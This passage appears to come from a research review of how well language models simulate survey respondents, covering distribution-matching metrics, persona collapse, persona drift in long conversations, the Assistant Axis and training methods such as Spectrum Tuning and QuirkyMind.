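The result runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Suppose a group answers a question 60% yes and 40% no, while a model answers 90% yes and 10% no. The distance is ½ × (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.3, so 30% of the model's answers would have to change to match the group. A model that always says yes scores 0.4, and one that guesses evenly scores 0.1. The even guess has the smallest distance of the three but contains no information about the group, so a model's score is evidence of knowledge only if it beats the even guess.

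*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) used this measure to compare three ways of getting a distribution from a model: asking it to state the percentages, asking it to write a sequence of 30 answers as if from 30 group members, and reading the probabilities it assigned to the answer letters. The paper tested five models on questions from OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA and on a new set of ratings of how likely people were to read 235 books.

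GPT-4 scored 0.229 when it stated percentages, 0.278 when it wrote a sequence of 30 answers and 0.550 when scored by its token probabilities for a single answer. The scores measure distance from the group's true distribution of answers, so lower is better, and a uniform guess scored 0.363. GPT-4 therefore had useful information about the groups, since its percentages and sequences beat the uniform guess, but its token probabilities did worse than that guess. Some of the difference between percentages and sequences is sampling noise, because 30 draws from the true distribution would score 0.115 on average. The difference was larger for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which scored 0.226 with percentages and 0.325 with sequences.

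Meister and colleagues used a biased coin for a simpler test of sampling that doesn't require knowledge of public opinion. They told a model the probability that the coin would land heads and asked it to simulate a flip. If that probability is 0.7, the model should give the token for heads a probability of 0.7. The token probabilities were often far from the value given in the prompt. The results were much closer when the model wrote out 30 flips or stated the probability.

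This matters for silicon sampling because researchers usually ask each persona one question at a time and sample the reply from the model's token probabilities. If those probabilities are too concentrated on one answer, personas with the same description will nearly all give that answer. Differences between personas can restore some of the spread, but only if the model uses them correctly. Meister and colleagues suggest asking the model for percentages and using separate software to draw the simulated answers from them.

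They also found that persona prompts produced stereotypes outside politics. When asked how likely they were to read a book, models answering as Democrats gave "very likely" a 25% probability, but only 12% of the real Democrats in the study chose that answer. Showing the models the group's real answers to five similar questions greatly reduced this error. It also improved overall alignment for every model except GPT-3.5, so a little human data can supply some of the information that a group label leaves out.

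Stating percentages also has a drawback. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) prompted three open models to answer as people from 66 countries and regions. On about 37% of questions, the answer with the highest stated percentage was not the one with the highest token probability. A model may therefore describe a country well but give a different answer when asked to speak for it. Stated percentages and token probabilities were about equally good at identifying a country's most common answer, so stated percentages were better mainly at matching the spread of answers.

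Even a good score on spread can be an accident. When OLMo-3.1-32B stated percentages without any country prompt, Mongolia was the second-best match among the 66 countries and regions, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Mongolian opinion is spread almost evenly across the answers, and the model's percentages were also fairly even.

Newer models have not clearly improved at sampling. Liu, Kaneko and Chu's results imply an average total variation distance of about 0.58 for the token probabilities of GPT-4.1, released in 2025. That is no better than GPT-4's 0.550, although the two studies did not use identical prompts.

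### Combinations of answers

A simulated population can also fail because its members are too alike or combine opinions in ways that real people don't. Xiao and colleagues call the first problem persona collapse, where personas with different profiles give similar answers. To measure it, they treated each set of answers to a 44-item personality test as a point and drew a sphere around the point for each of 2,058 real people, extending it to nearby real people. Coverage is the share of these spheres that contain at least one persona.

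In Xiao and colleagues' study, coverage ranged from 0.06 to 0.80 across eight models. Qwen3-4B had the highest coverage, but its answers varied in only about half as many independent ways as people's did. CoSER-Llama-8B chose the middle option for 83.7% of its answers. The researchers built the personas by combining attributes, sometimes in unusual ways, and did not match them to the real people. Some of the difference between the models' answers and people's may come from the personas rather than the models.

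The collapse did not always follow group stereotypes. On 131 moral scenarios, a persona's political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's answers, whereas Shor and colleagues found that party dominated answers about policy. A political label can therefore affect a model's answers too much on one kind of question and hardly at all on another.

Coverage measures whether a persona falls inside a sphere, but not how far away it is if it is outside. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, use the distances themselves. They take 100 questions from each of two surveys of Americans, the World Values Survey and the American National Election Studies (ANES). They represent each respondent as a list of 100 answers and define the distance between two respondents as their average disagreement across the questions.

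Their measure, the respondent coverage gap, compares real people and personas who share the same demographic attributes. For each real person, they find the nearest persona and record the distance. They take the 95th percentile of these distances, which focuses on the people whom the personas represent worst without letting a few outliers decide the result. Then they divide by the same figure for the distance from each real person to the nearest other real person:

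gap = *d*₉₅(people → personas) / *d*₉₅(people → other people).

If the two distances are 0.25 and 0.20, for example, the gap is 1.25. A gap of 1 means the personas cover the population as well as another sample of real people would.

Kumagae and Kaneko tested six language models, including GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, against three simple statistical methods that used the real survey data. The first method drew each answer from the human totals for that question, regardless of the simulated person's other answers. The second, a latent class model, divided people into two types and drew each answer from the totals for the simulated person's type. The third, a Gaussian copula, reproduced both the totals and how answers to pairs of questions tend to go together.

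| Source of simulated respondents | World Values Survey | ANES |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample of real people | 1.001 | 1.000 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.041 | 1.091 |
| Latent class model | 1.105 | 1.143 |
| Six models, after correcting their answer totals | 1.126–1.150 | 1.178–1.232 |
| Independent draws from human totals | 1.158 | 1.250 |
| Six models, as prompted | 1.199–1.275 | 1.277–1.370 |

All six models did worse than the independent draws, which used the right totals for every question. When Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted the models' answers to match those totals, all six did better than the independent draws. The models' answers therefore reflected something about which opinions go together, but errors on individual questions had outweighed it. Even after the adjustment, their combinations of answers were less realistic than those from the latent class model and the copula, which are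 fairly simple statistical models.

The models failed in different ways. Llama-3.3-70B, Gemma-4-12B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite produced personas that resembled some real respondents but left others unrepresented. On the ANES, the other three models also produced personas unlike any real respondent. Older measures can miss both problems. On the World Values Survey, the independent draws scored 0.994 on one established measure of the relationships between questions, almost the same as the 0.995 for two halves of the human sample. That measure compares patterns across demographic groups, so shuffling the answers among people within a group doesn't change it.

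Including all of a persona's earlier answers in the prompt, instead of at most three as in the main test, reduced the gap for every model on both surveys. In two of the twelve cases, the model clearly beat the independent draws. The larger GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro slightly beat those draws on the ANES. No setting beat the copula. Adding personas reduced the gap only slowly. With 10,000 personas for every 100 real people, three open models still had gaps of 1.09 to 1.13 on the World Values Survey, while the same number of independent draws had a gap of 1.003.

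## Whether prompted views last, and whether training steers better

Most of the studies so far scored a model's first answers after a persona prompt. In practice, the persona has to last through a conversation, and people reword their prompts and use them with newer models. Developers can also train a model to take on perspectives, which may work better than describing them in a prompt.

### Persona drift

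Persona drift is the weakening of an assigned persona as a conversation goes on. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured this weakening for system prompt instructions in general. They gave each of two copies of a chatbot its own system prompt and had them talk to each other for eight rounds. To test a chatbot at a given round, they replaced its partner's message with a probe question and scored the reply with a short program. For example, if the system prompt was "Always reply in French", the program estimated the probability that the reply was in French.

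Across 200 conversations, Meta's LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its own system prompt and began to follow its partner's. GPT-3.5 drifted too. Li and colleagues suggested that the cause is attention decay. To produce each new token (a word or part of a word), a model gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The share that goes to the system prompt is

π(*t*) = Σ α*ₜ*ᵢ, summed over the tokens *i* of the system prompt.

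In a smaller Llama 2 model, this share stayed nearly constant while the chatbot wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns. If the model had spread its attention evenly, the share would have shrunk smoothly as the text grew. Li and colleagues call the link between attention and drift a hypothesis, because they had observed only that the two occur together. They also found that boosting attention to the system prompt made models follow it for longer. That supports the hypothesis, though the boost might help even if the drift had another cause.

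*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) ran much longer tests on seven newer models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models played eight fictional characters, such as HAL 9000, for over 100 rounds. In some conversations the user interviewed the character, and in others asked for practical help, such as a recipe. The researchers cut each conversation off at ten points and asked the same test questions at each.

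The characters' knowledge, style and consistency all declined, especially when the user wanted practical help. Scores on a personality test moved away from the character's and toward those of the same model with no persona. Larger models drifted less, but even the largest drifted significantly. The models still had access to the description, because the conversations fit within their context windows (the amount of text a model can process at once). Few users would see the full decline, because the conversations were longer than 99.99% of those in a large collection of real chatbot use.

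Drift can also appear much sooner. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play students with ADHD telling a friend about their school day. Each of the 1,200 conversations had 28 turns, half of them by the student. After every four turns, four judge models rated the symptoms visible in that stretch on a scale from 0 to 54. The researchers also tried several ways of correcting the drift. The last column of the table covers the period after turn 8, when corrections could begin to have an effect.

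| Correction | First rating | Last rating | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two-sentence reminder | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Full persona prompt repeated | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Instructions about specific behaviours | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The reminders and repeated prompts in the table followed a fixed schedule. Sending them only when the ratings had shifted gave no consistent advantage. Another model wrote the specific instructions after comparing the student's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the start. That model used the same questionnaire as the judges, so the 87% may partly reflect instructions tailored to the questionnaire. Some of the decline may also come from the subject of the conversation, since a student who has finished describing a chaotic lesson gives the judges less to rate.

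These experiments measured behaviour, and opinions may last longer. In two related studies, *Stable Personas* (2026) and *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), models playing people with ADHD gave stable answers when asked about their symptoms, even as observers saw fewer symptoms in their conversation. In the second study's school scenario, the observers' ratings fell only when the conversation was unscripted. A model might similarly give the prompted view when asked directly but stop expressing it otherwise.

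Debate may make a persona harder to maintain. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites Baltaji and colleagues (2024), who found that personas became less stable when instructions encouraged a group of models to debate.

When a persona fades, the model's default behaviour tends to replace it. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) found the same pattern with tone. Over 100 turns, personas prompted to be cold became warmer in all three models tested, and sarcastic ones became less hostile. In single answers, by contrast, Liu, Diab and Fried found that models fell back on the stereotype of the persona's group and showed little pull toward their own defaults. A prompted view may therefore give way to the group stereotype early in a conversation and to the model's default views later, though no study here tested an incongruous political persona over a long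 conversation.

### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a model's default persona in its activations, the numbers a network computes while processing text. They studied three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and asked the same 240 questions in every role. A judge model removed the answers in which the model didn't take on the role. The researchers then averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get a vector, or list of numbers, representing each role.

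The researchers then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In all three models, the main direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as evaluator and consultant. The model's ordinary, unprompted answers lay close to the consultant end. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis as

*v* = (average activation of the default Assistant) − (average of the role vectors).

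They tested whether the axis affects role-taking by adding or subtracting multiples of *v* while the models wrote. Pushing a model away from the Assistant made it more likely to take on a role fully. When Qwen was prompted to be an economist and asked where it came from, it normally answered that Alibaba had developed it, but when pushed away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger pushes often produced mystical or theatrical prose. These results fit the idea that a post-trained model plays its characters as an Assistant acting a part, and that the Assistant can remain partly visible.

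The axis also seems to exist before post-training creates the Assistant. When Lu and colleagues steered base models toward the Assistant end, the models more often described themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. Post-training may therefore build on human characters that the model learned from pre-training text.

Lu and colleagues use "persona drift" to mean a model moving away from its default Assistant persona, which is the opposite of a prompted persona fading back into it. They measured it in simulated conversations of up to 15 turns with no persona prompt. The models stayed close to the Assistant when they helped with code or writing, but moved away when the user was in emotional distress or wanted to discuss the nature of AI. How close a model was to the Assistant depended mainly on the user's latest message, which explained 53% to 77% of the variation.

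That result suggests a reason personas fade faster under practical requests. Lu and colleagues found that how-to questions and well-defined tasks keep a model near the Assistant end of the axis. If such questions have the same effect on a model playing a character, each request for a recipe would pull it back toward the Assistant, but Lu and colleagues didn't test this. The axis measures only how Assistant-like a model is, so a hawkish persona and a dovish one could score the same.

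### Changes of wording and model

Lutz and colleagues showed that the format of a persona prompt affects how much a model stereotypes. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked whether measurements made with one prompt or model hold for another. They tested 57 attributes, from religion to sleep quality, on seven pairs of small open models, each pair consisting of a base model and its post-trained version.

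A persona effect is the change in a model's answer when one attribute changes. For a question *q* with options A and B and a persona prompt *P*, Zhou and colleagues compute the log odds

*z*(*q*, *P*) = log *p*(A | *q*, *P*) − log *p*(B | *q*, *P*).

The effect is the difference in *z* between two prompts that differ in only one attribute. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 80% when the persona likes risk and 50% when the persona avoids it. The log odds *z* are 1.39 and 0, so the effect is 1.39.

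The researchers next described how post-training changes these effects by fitting a multiplier, called a gain, for each attribute and type of question. If the gain for religion is 2, training doubled the effect of stating a religion. They fitted the gains on 181 questions and used them to predict answers to 45 new ones. In OLMo-3, the first stage of post-training amplified the effect for 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and question type, but it weakened the effect of gender on all three types of question.

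Gains fitted on one prompt wording predicted less well when the prompt was reworded. Zhou and colleagues rescaled the old gains to suit the new wording, but gains fitted on that wording still did significantly better in all six pairs tested. In three pairs, the old gains did worse than a single multiplier for all attributes.

The reason is that rewording changed which attributes mattered most. With the average gain removed, the correlations between the old and new gains were only 0.15 to 0.63. With the average left in, they were 0.97 to 0.99, because most gains were close to that average. For example, suppose the gains for age and religion are 1.1 and 0.9 with the old wording and 0.9 and 1.1 with the new one. Their correlation with the average left in is 0.98, but the old gains rank the two attributes in the wrong order. Using the old gains to predict the new ones also gives about four times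 the squared error of using 1.0 for both. The study doesn't explain what inside the models causes the change.

When the researchers replaced only the worked examples in the prompt, however, the old gains still helped in four of six pairs. But gains from one model were of little use for another. With one overall adjustment, gains taken from another model did worse than a single multiplier in 40 of 42 transfers. A more flexible adjustment removed the significant losses but brought no significant benefit. People who rely on a persona prompt therefore need to test it again after they reword it or change models.

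Longer descriptions may also weaken the effect of each trait. When Zhou and colleagues put a trait into a full profile of a person, its effect in the base models was only 2% to 10% of its effect in a short prompt. These figures are rough because effects this small are sensitive to rounding in the calculations, but they suggest that an unusual opinion could have little influence if it is one line in a long biography.

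### Responsive models and human answers

A model that responds more strongly to personas can match real people less well. Zhou and colleagues compared versions of the same model on OpinionQA's survey data. In six of eight comparisons, the version that responded more to personas fitted the human answers worse. The largest difference, for Qwen2.5, was 1.41 nats (a logarithmic unit of prediction error), which means the more responsive version assigned people's actual answers about a quarter of the probability that the other version did, on a geometric average.

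Most of this error came from overconfidence. Suppose 60% of conservatives and 40% of liberals support a policy. A model that predicts 95% and 5% responds strongly to party and has the direction right, but it is much less accurate than one that predicts 55% and 45%. Temperature calibration, which uses human data to make a model's probabilities less extreme, reduced the extra error from choosing the more responsive version to at most 0.005 nats.

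Calibration can't correct a model that has the groups in the wrong order. On a separate set of survey questions, the models correctly identified which group was more likely to give a particular answer only 57% to 70% of the time, while two halves of the human sample agreed on this 95% of the time. The more responsive version was always the post-trained one, so the study can't separate the effect of responsiveness from other effects of training.

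### Spectrum Tuning

If ordinary post-training makes models overconfident, a different kind of post-training might avoid the problem. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) propose one in *Spectrum Tuning*. They study what they call in-context steerability, a model's ability to use new information in a prompt to override the predictions it would otherwise make. For example, a model might predict a person's next survey answer from that person's earlier ones.

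Their training data come from more than 40 sources and include survey answers, people's preferences between chatbot replies, and random numbers. Each task has a description and a series of examples, often all from one person. Training starts from a base model and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a task and put its examples in random order after the description. One time in five, leave the description out.
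2. Have the model predict each example's output from everything before it.
3. Score only those outputs, using the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct one.
4. Adjust the model to lower that score, and go through the data only once.

The score rewards honest probabilities. If 70% of the people who fit a description answer yes, a model that predicts yes with probability *p* has an average loss of

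−0.7 log *p* − 0.3 log(1 − *p*),

which is lowest at *p* = 0.7. On the first output, the model has only the description to go on, so it does best by spreading its probability across the plausible answers. As it sees more of the person's answers, it does best by narrowing that spread. A single pass through the data makes it harder for the model to memorise answers.

Sorensen and colleagues first measured how standard instruction tuning affects this ability, using models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons with base models and raised it in 7. On general tests of knowledge and skill, it was more likely to raise scores than lower them. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning may give models tendencies too strong for examples to override, or train them too heavily on tasks with one right answer.

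They then tested Spectrum Tuning on data sources not used in its training. Across 15 multiple-choice comparisons with the base models, its accuracy was about the same in 10, better in 3 and worse in 2. Its loss was lower in 14 of the 15, so it mainly improved the probabilities assigned to the answers.

Gemma 3 12B predicted individual answers to the World Values Survey with 42.6% accuracy after Spectrum Tuning, compared with 42.1% for the base model and 40.4% for the instruction-tuned model. The corresponding losses were 1.36, 1.50 and 4.10. This means the instruction-tuned model gave the person's actual answer a typical probability of under 2%, compared with 26% after Spectrum Tuning. The instruction-tuned model chose the right answer almost as often as the others but was far too confident when it was wrong.

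These results are compatible with Liu, Diab and Fried's finding that models trained with human feedback were easier to steer, because the two studies tested different abilities. Liu and colleagues stated the stance in the prompt, and a model scored well if it argued for that stance every time. Sorensen and colleagues tested whether a model could infer an unfamiliar pattern from a few examples and give reasonable probabilities for what came next. A model can become better at following a stated view even as it becomes worse at inferring one from examples. The comparisons also differ, since Liu and colleagues compared two kinds of post-trained model and no base models.

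Zhou and colleagues' work suggests how both results could arise. In OLMo-3, training on preferred replies made persona effects 1.8 times as large on average, and multiplying all the effects by the same number accounted for most of the change. Larger effects would help a model argue for a stated position but could also make its survey predictions too extreme.

### Training for incongruous personas

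Unlike Spectrum Tuning, which is a general method, Chu and colleagues' QuirkyMind is meant specifically for incongruous personas. It leaves the language model's weights fixed and trains small additional components called adapters. It converts a written backstory into a numerical summary and gives this to the model alongside the text. Training then moves the model's internal representation of the persona toward the answer the real person gave and away from the other options. A further step trains the model to put the answer into words.

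Chu and colleagues tested the method on Pew survey respondents who were not in the training data. Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy across seven topics rose from 28.8% with an ordinary persona prompt to 40.7% with QuirkyMind. Small models from the Qwen and Mistral families improved by about 10 and 12 points. Llama's accuracy rose from 13.8% to 48.4% on politics but fell from 19.2% to 18.5% on religion.

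Llama's 48.4% on politics with QuirkyMind is doubtful. The paper also reports results separately for congruous and incongruous personas, where Llama scores 17.9% and 12.3% on politics, the same as with the ordinary prompt. Those two scores can't average to 48.4%. If politics did not improve, Llama's overall gain would be about 7 points instead of 12.

The comparison shows that QuirkyMind as a whole can predict survey answers better than a persona prompt alone. It doesn't show that training is the reason, because QuirkyMind also gives the model some of the respondent's answers to earlier questions. An untrained model might also improve if its prompt included those answers. A fairer test would give both models the same information.

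In the same paper, Llama with standard adapter training alone averaged about 28% across the seven topics, no better than with the ordinary prompt, which suggests that adding adapters is not enough. Training on personas doesn't guarantee variety either, since CoSER-Llama-8B, a model built for role-play, still showed persona collapse.

It is also unclear whether QuirkyMind solves the problem of incongruity. Llama's accuracy rose by 5.5 points for incongruous personas and 6.8 points for congruous ones, so the method did not close the gap between them. Chu and colleagues call a persona incongruous when the person's view differs from the most common view in their group. That definition fits 61% of their data, including many personas that are much less unusual than a liberal who wants a larger military.

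Training may do more to prevent drift. Leins and colleagues report that Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) rewarded models for staying in character over many turns, which reduced inconsistency by over 55%. But this training requires access to a model's weights. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the weights of their leading models, so most users of those models can only change the prompt.
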